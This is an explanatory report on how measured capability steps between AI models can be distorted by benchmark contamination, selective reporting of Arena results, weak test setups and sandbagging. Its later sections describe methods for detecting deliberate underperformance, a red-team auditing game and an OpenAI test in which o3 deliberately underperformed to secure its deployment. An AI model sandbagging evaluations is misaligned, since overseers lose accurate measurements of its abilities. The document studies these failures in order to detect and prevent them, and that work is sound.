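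OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 rounds per problem, trying different prompts to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced details of some problems or repairs. Gemini needed only a problem's ID to reproduce details of the description and the repair word for word. The experiment shows that answers leaked, but OpenAI did not publish the share of problems that each model had memorized, so the results don't measure how much the leak raised scores.

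### GSM1k, a fresh copy of an old test

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to write a new test that is just as hard as the old one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. Their company, Scale AI, paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

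The new test was matched to the old one on the estimated number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. Nineteen people then tried to pick out the one new problem in groups of five. They were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a separate trial, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was about as hard as the old one or slightly easier.

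The worst-affected model scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. GPT-4o, for example, scored 93.1% on GSM8k and 92.9% on the newer GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues thought strong models had probably learned to solve such problems even if they had also seen the answers.

Memorization explained only part of the gap between scores on the old and fresh tests. Models that assigned higher probability to the old test's text tended to lose more points, with clear exceptions. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen the version of a model that did best on the public test. A fresh test removes those advantages too, so the gap would include their effects as well as contamination.

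### Detecting contamination from outside

Writing a fresh copy of SWE-bench Verified would be much harder, so researchers have looked for ways to identify the contaminated problems in the existing one. The method of Wu and colleagues needs only a model's text output and the public history of each project:

1. **Did the model train on this project?** The researchers show the model the start of a piece of code and see whether it can supply the next word exactly. They choose words that are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. Many correct answers suggest that the model has seen the project.
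2. **Was the repair there to see?** They check whether the project still contained the repair, or equivalent code, just before the model's training data ends.

They tried this on three open models with known training data. Its accuracy score was about 0.9, which means that it would rank a random contaminated problem above a random clean one about 90% of the time. They then applied it to published results on SWE-bench Verified, using the best submission for each model:

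| Model | Score on all 500 problems | Score on apparently clean problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% |

The method can miss a fix that was in an earlier copy of the project but had disappeared by the cutoff, so some of the "clean" problems may also be contaminated.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, instead disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. The four models they tested scored between 6.0 and 14.4 points lower on the disguised version of SWE-bench Verified, and renaming had the largest effect.

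Disguised code might simply be harder to work with, so they also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 problems newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. The number of actions is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% on the new problems, which suggests that the model had relied on knowing the old projects.

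### Which way contamination moves a step

Contamination raises a model's score, but its effect on a scaling step depends on which model is contaminated. Suppose the baseline model's true score is 60%, the new model's is 80%, and leaked answers let a contaminated model solve half of the problems it would otherwise fail.

| Contaminated model | Baseline score | New score | Step in points | Step in log-odds |
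|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 80% | 20 | 0.98 |
| New model only | 60% | 90% | 30 | 1.79 |
| Baseline only | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 80% | 90% | 10 | 0.81 |

When both models are contaminated, the baseline gains 20 points and the new model gains only 10, because it had fewer failures left to fix, so the step between them halves. In general, if leaked answers fix the same share of each model's failures, the step in points shrinks by that share.

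The last column gives each step in log-odds. A model's odds are its successes divided by its failures, so a score of 60% gives odds of 1.5, 80% gives 4 and 90% gives 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The true step is ln(4) − ln(1.5) = 0.98, and the contaminated step is ln(9) − ln(4) = 0.81. Contamination therefore shrinks the step by 17% when measured in log-odds, compared with 50% when measured in percentage points.

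Turning half of a model's failures into successes doubles its odds of success and then adds 1. The doubling applies to both models, so it cancels out when they are compared. Only the added 1 distorts the step, and it matters less when the odds are high.

The choice of scale could decide whether a developer breaks a limit. A limit of 15 points would allow the contaminated step of 10 but not the true step of 20. Both steps would exceed a limit of about 0.74 in log-odds, which is three quarters of the true step. Capability indices based on item response theory generally use a scale like log-odds, which is one advantage they have over raw scores.

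Measuring the step in log-odds does not correct for contamination when only the baseline model was trained on test answers. This can happen if a developer starts filtering test answers out of its training data between the two models. Filtering is good practice, but a developer that wanted the step to look small could filter the new model's data and keep citing the old model's inflated score.

In published results, steps have moved in both directions. The first two rows below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last comes from Wu and colleagues.

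| Step | Public test | Fresh or apparently clean problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B | 36.1 points | 33.2 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3 70B Instruct | 16.2 points | 21.0 points |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 24.6 points | 31.1 points |

In the first row, the newer model gained more from the public test, so the step looked larger. In the second, the smaller model gained more, so the step looked smaller. Meta released these two models together, but they differ greatly in size. Neither effect is very robust. With a different prompt, the first disappeared and the second fell from 4.8 points to 1.5.

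The third row closely matches the worked example. GPT-4o failed 66.7% of its apparently clean problems and 52.8% of the full set, while GPT-5 failed 35.6% and 28.2%. Both models' failure rates were therefore about a fifth lower on the full set, as was the step between the models. The step shrank almost as much in log-odds, from 1.29 to 1.05, because GPT-4o's odds were low.

This suggests another explanation for a trend that Wu and colleagues attributed to better generalization in newer models. Removing contaminated problems lowered scores by 42.5% for GPT-4 but by only 10.3% for GPT-5. Leaked answers may have helped GPT-5 as much as GPT-4o on problems each would otherwise have failed, but GPT-5 had fewer of those problems.

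The comparison is rough. The clean sets had only 129 problems for GPT-4o and 149 for GPT-5, so chance could easily account for several points, and the two submissions may have used different software to run the models. The clean sets also had more hard problems. After adjusting for the benchmark's difficulty categories, the step on clean problems is still about 32 points, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

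A developer can also shrink a step by excluding problems that a model may have memorized. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper introducing a newer coding benchmark, Anthropic screened SWE-bench problems for signs of memorization and excluded the flagged ones from Claude Opus 4.7's main scores. This is reasonable, but it requires a judgment about what counts as a sign. Suppose a new model solves 80 of 100 problems and the developer excludes 20 of those 80 as possibly memorized. The score falls to 60 out of 80, or 75%. If the baseline's score stays at 60%, the step falls from 20 points to 15. An auditor could prevent this by removing the same problems from both models' scores and checking how the result changes with a stricter or looser screen.

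### When the test runs out of room

A step can also look small because the test has no harder problems left. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR noted in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

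The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long. If a baseline model had a true time horizon of 16 hours and its successor had one of 64, the evaluator might have to report "at least 16 hours" for both, and the fourfold step would not show up in the results even though nobody had cheated.

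The method of analysis also matters more near the ceiling. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated the time horizons of recent models. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20% but had less effect on older models. If it lowered a new model's time horizon by 20% and left the baseline's unchanged, a fourfold step would become 3.2-fold. METR published its correction, but a developer analyzing its own results could choose whichever defensible method gave the smaller step.

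Log-odds can help when a test is nearly full. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, gives scores for that model and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Step in points | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 1.30 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 1.12 |

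The step on SWE-bench Pro is almost twice as large as the step on SWE-bench Verified in percentage points, but slightly smaller in log-odds. A developer that wanted the step to look small could report it in percentage points on Verified, the older test, without changing the model or the evaluation.

But using log-odds assumes that a perfect score is possible. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems that OpenAI found, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%. A model at 80.9% would then have less than 3 points left to gain, not 19, and even the log-odds scale would understate its progress. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 problems. It could have memorized the original repairs or guessed what the tests required. The summary reports that the model's gains remained after Anthropic screened for memorized answers.

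### Private and fresh tests

Private tests keep the answers out of public training data, and new tests can be newer than the models they evaluate. Both cost much more than reusing a public benchmark. GSM1k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem. Its writers produced 2,108 problems to get the final 1,205.

Long software tasks are far more expensive. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks to learn how long they take. If three experts each attempted 50 new 40-hour tasks, they would need 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. METR then runs each model six times on each task, and typically needs at least one to two weeks per model, partly because people have to check for cheating. A rule that required a full evaluation after every small step would add that delay to each step.

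A cheaper option is to collect new problems from public projects after the models' training data ends, but the supply is limited. With 110 problems, the number Chen and colleagues used, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which is too imprecise to enforce a limit of 10 points. The answers are also public, so later models can train on them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a temporary replacement, although it had already found some contamination there, which was rarer and less severe than in SWE-bench Verified.

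A private test can also leak, because an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model. Zhang and colleagues believed developers typically didn't train on such questions, but held back some extra problems in case developers did. When another company hosts an open model, METR requires the host not to keep any data from METR's private tasks.

When a new test replaces an old one, the evaluator also has to run the baseline model on it, so the developer has to keep that model available. Suppose the baseline scored 60% on last year's test, and the new model would score 80% on that test but scores 75% on a slightly harder replacement. Comparing the two published scores gives a step of 15 points instead of 20.

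If an outside evaluator writes the test and runs both models on it, the developer can't choose the questions or train on the answers. The developer could still make the new model score low on purpose, even if the questions are secret.

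## Llama 4 on the Chatbot Arena and the choice of which result to report

A developer usually tests several versions of a model on many benchmarks, so it can change the size of the measured step by choosing which accurate scores to report. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score on the Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by popular vote. The score belonged to a different version of the model from the one Meta released.

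### How votes become ratings

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A user types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The Arena then fits one rating per model to all the votes, using a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model. On the Arena's scale, the difference between two ratings gives the odds that one model beats the other:

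odds that A beats B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating) ÷ 400)

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. The method can compare two models that haven't met directly through opponents they share.

Chatbot Arena users write their own prompts, so there is no fixed list of answers to leak. But users vote for the answer they prefer, and they can prefer an answer for its style.

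### The experimental Maverick

In its announcement, Meta gave a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That put it in second place, above GPT-4o. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that it was slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers soon noticed that the model on the Arena was not the one they could download. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

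A Meta spokesperson called the Llama 4 version on the Arena a "chat optimized version" and said the company experimented with all types of custom variants. The Verge, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, noted that submitting this version did not explicitly break the Arena's rules. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on April 8, the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. The Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to tighten its policies and test the released version.

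Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version came 32nd, behind several models that were already months old. It did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives it a score of 132 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI tracked at the time. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable, but some of the fall from second place was probably due to style.

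### Changing the model or changing the report

Meta tuned the experimental version to please voters. This was targeted optimization, in which a developer changes a model to raise its score on a particular test. Meta also used that version's score to advertise Maverick, which was selective reporting because it changed only what Meta published.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated both practices in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million Arena battles and records of 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

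"The Leaderboard Illusion" studied targeted optimization by fine-tuning three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. The copies received the same amount of training, but each had a different share of Arena conversations in its training data. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
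|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark, fell slightly. Developers can collect suitable training data by entering models in the Arena, since they receive the prompts users send to those models. Many prompts also recur. In the sample Singh and colleagues examined, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January.

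LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself. The objection is fair. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena prompts.

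Developers could test private variants of their models anonymously on the Arena and publish only the result for the one they released. Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta variants there in the month before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. Google had 10 private variants on the main Arena between January and March. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't calculate how much Meta had gained by choosing which result to publish.

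"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a small experiment in which researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in the Arena without telling LMArena. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference was within the margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the paper's criticism of selective reporting, because a developer that publishes only the higher rating benefits from that error.

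### How much selection can change a score

Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants, and each measured score equals the true score plus a random, normally distributed error. The highest score will tend to come from a variant with a large positive error. The table shows how far the best and worst scores are from the true score on average, in standard deviations of the error.

| Variants tested | Expected best result | Expected worst result |
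|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.56 | −0.56 |
| 10 | +1.54 | −1.54 |
| 27 | +2.00 | −2.00 |
| 50 | +2.25 | −2.25 |

The first few variants add the most. Going from 1 variant to 10 adds about 1.5 standard deviations, while going from 27 to 50 adds only 0.25.

The size of this effect in Arena points depends on the error in each variant's score. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of that error is roughly 347 ÷ √votes, or about 6 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 12 or 13 points too high, and the best of 50 about 14 points too high. LMArena's analysis gave a similar figure, around 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

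Singh and colleagues reported much larger effects from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena complained that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Even the smaller gain requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times the error from 3,000 votes.

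A spread that large is possible if the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two different candidates for the final version of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. But a developer that picks the better of two different models has found one that voters like more, and further votes should confirm it. LMArena considers this a benefit of private testing. LMArena's estimate is more convincing for equal variants, but it leaves out what a developer can gain by making many different variants and keeping the one voters prefer.

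### What the Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended permanently publishing every result, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three. LMArena instead said it would make clear that every developer may test multiple variants, within the limits of its system. It continued to publish results only for publicly available models.

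Arena did address the random error. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since September 18, 2025, a model tested anonymously before its release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough fresh votes. If a developer chose a variant because of a lucky score, the new votes should bring its rating closer to its true value. They won't correct for targeted optimization, because new voters will probably like the same style.

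By June 2026, the Arena had reached $100 million in annualized revenue from paid evaluations, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.

Small errors now matter more for a model's rank because the top models' scores are close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings, shows that only 2 points separated seventh and tenth place in late November, when the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527. Even a rating based on 27,189 votes had a margin of error of 5 points in September.

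In the same November ranking, Claude Fable 5.2, new that week, and Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the Arena in February, both have 1503 points. A developer that wanted to report a small step could cite this tie without choosing a weak variant or altering either model. IT之家 cautions that the ratings reflect users' subjective preferences, not absolute ability.

### Choosing results to make a step look small

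Meta wanted a high score, but a developer under a limit could use the same methods to get a low one. Suppose the baseline's true rating is 1450 and the new model's is 1480. The developer tests 27 equally strong variants of each, and each measured rating has a standard error of 6 points.

| What the developer publishes | Baseline | New model | Apparent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random result for each | 1450 | 1480 | 30 |
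| The new model's worst result | 1450 | 1468 | 18 |
| The baseline's best result | 1462 | 1480 | 18 |
| Both | 1462 | 1468 | 6 |

Selection hides four fifths of the step, although every published number is a real test result.

More votes would reduce this error. With 30,000 votes per variant instead of about 3,000, the standard error would be roughly 2 points, and choosing both extremes would hide about 8 points instead of 24.

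Real differences between variants are harder to deal with. If the true ratings of the new model's 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the weakest will be about 40 points below the average. The developer could release that variant and publish its rating, while keeping the strongest one for its own use. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the released variant's true rating is low. A limit on scaling steps would therefore have to apply to the developer's strongest variant, whether or not it is released.

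Leaving out benchmarks can have a similar effect. Say a new model gains 30 points on one benchmark, 20 on another and an average of 6.25 on eight more. The average gain on all ten is 10 points. If the developer omits the two with the largest gains, the average falls to 6.25. A capability index adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark, but it can't show that the model improved most on the missing ones. The developer may have a respectable reason for each omission, such as errors in the questions or signs of contamination.

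The experimental Maverick shows how tuning a model for a test can inflate the baseline for later comparisons. Suppose voters rate a tuned version 100 points above the plain one, and rate the developer's next model, which isn't tuned for voters, 80 points above the plain one. Compared with the tuned version's published rating, the new model appears 20 points worse. To produce this apparent decline, the developer only has to stop optimizing for the test, which it might do anyway if customers dislike long answers full of emoticons.

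A baseline model's rating can also become misleading if the model stops competing. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. They also simulated a ranking of four models while users gradually moved from one kind of task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because its rating still reflected the old tasks. As with a replaced benchmark, the evaluator would need to run the baseline again.

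### Preventing selective reporting

Medical researchers register their trials in advance so that they can't decide afterwards which outcome to emphasize. AI developers could similarly file a plan with an outside body before testing a new model. The plan would list the benchmarks, the baseline model, the number of runs and the method of combining the scores. Developers could add tests later but not remove any. If a test turned out to be faulty, they would still have to report the score and explain the problem.

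Registration would prevent a developer from dropping the benchmarks that moved most, but the developer could still register tests on which it expected little movement. It could often predict which tests those were from smaller models or early versions of the new one. An evaluator could reduce this problem by choosing the tests itself, or by drawing them at random from a long list after the developer had finished training. The list would also have to specify which variants count as the new model, because otherwise the developer could test 27 of them and register the weakest.

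Requiring developers to report all runs deals with variants more directly. If the 27 variants in the example are equally good, the average of their scores has an error of only about 1 point, so the extra tests make the measurement more accurate. If they differ, the evaluator can retest the strongest few and use the best of the new results, because the highest original score would be biased upward. That would distort the step if the developer had tested more variants of one model than of the other.

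The Arena could enforce such a rule for its own tests because it runs the battles and has the records. It couldn't know about tests that a developer ran on its own computers. Companies would also object to revealing unreleased products, though they could report those products' scores to a regulator in confidence.

When outsiders test a model, the developer loses most of its control over what gets published. Retesting each model once, with enough questions or votes, would eliminate the advantage of having picked a lucky or unlucky result. Epoch AI could do this for Maverick because Meta released the model's parameters. With a closed model, the evaluator has to trust that it is testing the right version. Singh and colleagues point out that a model on the Arena was not guaranteed to match the one its developer offered to customers. An evaluator enforcing a limit would need a way to confirm which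 model it had received, and preferably income that didn't come from the developers it was evaluating.

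## Deliberately low scores and weak testing

Even with the right model and a fresh test, the score depends on how hard the evaluator tries to get a good result. A developer can make a new model look weak by testing it badly, without changing the model or making a false statement. It can also make the model answer below its ability. Some models have done so without being told to.

### Thinking time, tools and attempts

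Reasoning models usually do better when they have longer to think. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has several effort levels that control how long it thinks. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gives it 43 on its Intelligence Index at low effort, 52 at medium and 57 at maximum. An average task takes 3.1 minutes at low effort and 19.2 minutes at maximum. If a baseline model scored 50 at its own maximum effort, the step to Astra would be 7 points with Astra at maximum effort, 2 at medium and −7 at low.

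The software around the model can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on interactive games whose rules the model has to work out. ARC Prize used two harnesses, which are programs that pass tasks to a model and carry out its actions. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

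| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model's scores range from 17.5% to 99.9%. The better harness also cost less at every effort level, so a developer couldn't cite cost as a reason to use the worse one. It could reasonably argue that a standard harness makes comparisons between companies fairer, but the model would still look much weaker than it is.

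Tools and prompts also affect scores. Epoch AI found that o3 did significantly better with tools than without. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

The number of attempts matters most when someone can recognize a correct answer, for example by running a program. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A developer that gave the baseline model ten attempts and the new model one could hide a very large step.

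Using the same settings for both models removes much of this error, but a new model may benefit more from long thinking than the old one did. Longer thinking accounted for some of o1's lead over GPT-4o, which was 77% to 48% on GPQA Diamond and 95% to 50% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. A test that gave both models little time to think would have hidden part of that lead. Testing each model at several settings and comparing the best results is safer. Testing only at the highest effort level isn't enough, because more thinking doesn't always help. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no extra thinking than at low effort.

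### Using more compute for answers and less for training

Inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a request, offers a way around limits on training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. Most abilities stop improving after that. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the usual amount can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

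A developer could leave training compute unchanged, use 1,000 times as much compute on each answer, and get about the same benefit as from a training run 100 times as large. Measured by training compute, this would not count as a scaling step. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adding the equivalent training compute to the model's count. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and used this way would then count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

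The exact ratios are doubtful now because they come from a 2023 analysis that predates reasoning models. Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that expensive answers make a product hard to sell at scale. This matters less to a developer that uses its model internally for a few valuable tasks, such as AI research. An outcome measure would detect the extra ability if evaluators gave the model as much time to think as the developer's own staff do.

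### Making a model score low on chosen tests

Greenblatt and colleagues compare sandbagging by AI companies to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' high emissions. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that this kind of deception is possible with language models. As Tice, Kreer and colleagues summarize the result in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), instructions or fine-tuning could lower a model's scores on particular tests while preserving its general performance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) adds that these tests included ones for dangerous abilities, and that whoever controlled the model could shape its scores at will.

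A developer can make a scaling step look smaller without a suspiciously low score. If the baseline scores 70% and the new model could score 80%, a score of 75% halves the measured step.

To study how to detect deliberately low scores, researchers train password-locked models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. With the password, they can measure a model's full ability, then check how much of it someone without the password can recover.

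### Recovering hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock such models through further training. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each example contains less information. Training on one type of problem also recovered performance on other types. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognize good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, provided the demonstrations weren't too poor.

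The method is less promising for a model whose hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. It also requires suitable examples for every test.

Tice and colleagues looked for a method that needs no examples. They added random noise to a model's parameters at about 100 different strengths, and repeated this with five sets of random numbers. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it can also disrupt whatever causes the model to underperform. They divided the best score with noise by the score without it:

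- **Normal models:** average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14
- **Sandbagging models:** average ratios between 1.18 and 10.3

A simple classifier using only these ratios was right 96.2% of the time on models left out of its training. Even normal models often had ratios slightly above 1, as expected when picking the best of several hundred noisy results.

Most of the models in that study had been prompted to do badly. The method did much worse when the UK AI Security Institute later added noise to two models that had been trained to sandbag. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they didn't, a difference too small to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

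### The UK auditing exercise

The institute's exercise is the most realistic test of detection so far. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained the models. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models.

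| Model | Behavior | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It raised false alarms on all three honest models at first, and on two of them at the end. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its stated confidence levels are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to win, but the mistakes were real.

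Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a smaller model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The red team had also given some models harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off tools for detecting deception. The blue team mistook Yew, a small model padded with layers that did nothing, for a larger one and found its poor results suspicious. An auditor who compares ability with compute could make the same mistake, because a model that looks weak for its size may just be inefficient.

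Training was the blue team's best method. The team trained a model on one correct answer from a test and then measured its score on that test again. This raised Cedar's score above the level its password unlocked. The team ran out of time to train Yew, or to train Oak on its hacking puzzles. When researchers trained Oak on one of the puzzles after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other tasks had no effect on its puzzle score, so an evaluator has to train a model on the tasks where it suspects deliberately low scores.

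Honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond. The size of the gain isn't a reliable sign either, since Oak's password raised its score on the puzzles by only 13 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore concluded that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

Evaluators can measure a scaling step by removing the underperformance, without proving whether it came from sandbagging or a poor test. For example, a baseline model might score 60% and a new model 62%, then 64% and 80% after the same brief training. The measured step would then be 16 points instead of 2. The baseline needs the same training because otherwise the ordinary benefit of training would exaggerate the step.

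This was one contest with a single blue team, and both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, so it can't provide reliable detection rates. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to. And training a reasoning model on another model's answers could disrupt its reasoning and lower its score.

### Results from 2026

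A newer method changes a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text, instead of its parameters. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared activations during honest answers with activations during sandbagging. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. They then replaced each activation vector h as follows:

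new h = h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here h·v is the position of the activations along that direction, and t* is the average position during honest answers. In one small model, the position was −28 during sandbagging and 68 during honest answers. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached about 31 and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero therefore recovered only 26% of the lost performance, while setting it to 68 recovered nearly all.

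Across eleven password-locked models, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about as much as further training did. Adding noise failed on all eleven. The method also worked on models that had learned through reinforcement learning to do badly on anything that looked like an evaluation.

However, Le and colleagues needed examples of each model answering honestly, which they could get by using the password or removing the cue. An auditor would need another way to get them. The direction also depends on how the sandbagging arose, so a direction learned from a prompted model doesn't work on a fine-tuned one.

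Other researchers have tried to detect sandbagging from answers alone. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives about 25%. A model that scores 10% on 100 such questions probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favored particular answer positions, for example by always choosing the second option, rather than avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation* proposes looking for that pattern, but acknowledges that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers. Neither method would help much if a developer only wanted to lower a score from 80% to 75%.

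Probes are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. They correctly warned about Cedar during the UK exercise, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the warning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes' performance varies between models and that they perform poorly on unfamiliar types of deception.

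### When the model chooses to score low

A model can also deliberately score low without its developer's involvement. In a test OpenAI reported in March 2026, o3 learned that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment. The released model deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at an earlier stage of training. Over training, o3 also reasoned more about being in an evaluation, but this increase did not appear in a version of the test where low scores would prevent deployment. This suggests that the reasoning was a response to the incentive to score low.

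If a model could answer 80% of questions correctly but deliberately failed a random 10.8% of them, it would score about 71%. That could hide most of an ordinary step. But OpenAI's test explicitly stated the reason to score low, and most tests don't. OpenAI also found that, as training progressed, o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight during ordinary tests of ability, though this is not the same as deliberately scoring low on them.

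OpenAI has seen similar growth in more recent training runs. If newer models are better at recognizing tests and more likely to act on that recognition, the new model will lose more points than the baseline, and even an honest developer will underestimate the step.

The two kinds of sandbagging call for different checks. A developer that arranges low scores has to write instructions or train the model, so there will be records and employees who know about it. But the developer can leave out of its own tests any method that would expose the deception. When the model sandbags without the developer's direction, the developer may want to find out and can use every available method. It may find the model's plan in its written reasoning, as OpenAI did, though OpenAI warns that models could stop writing such thoughts down.

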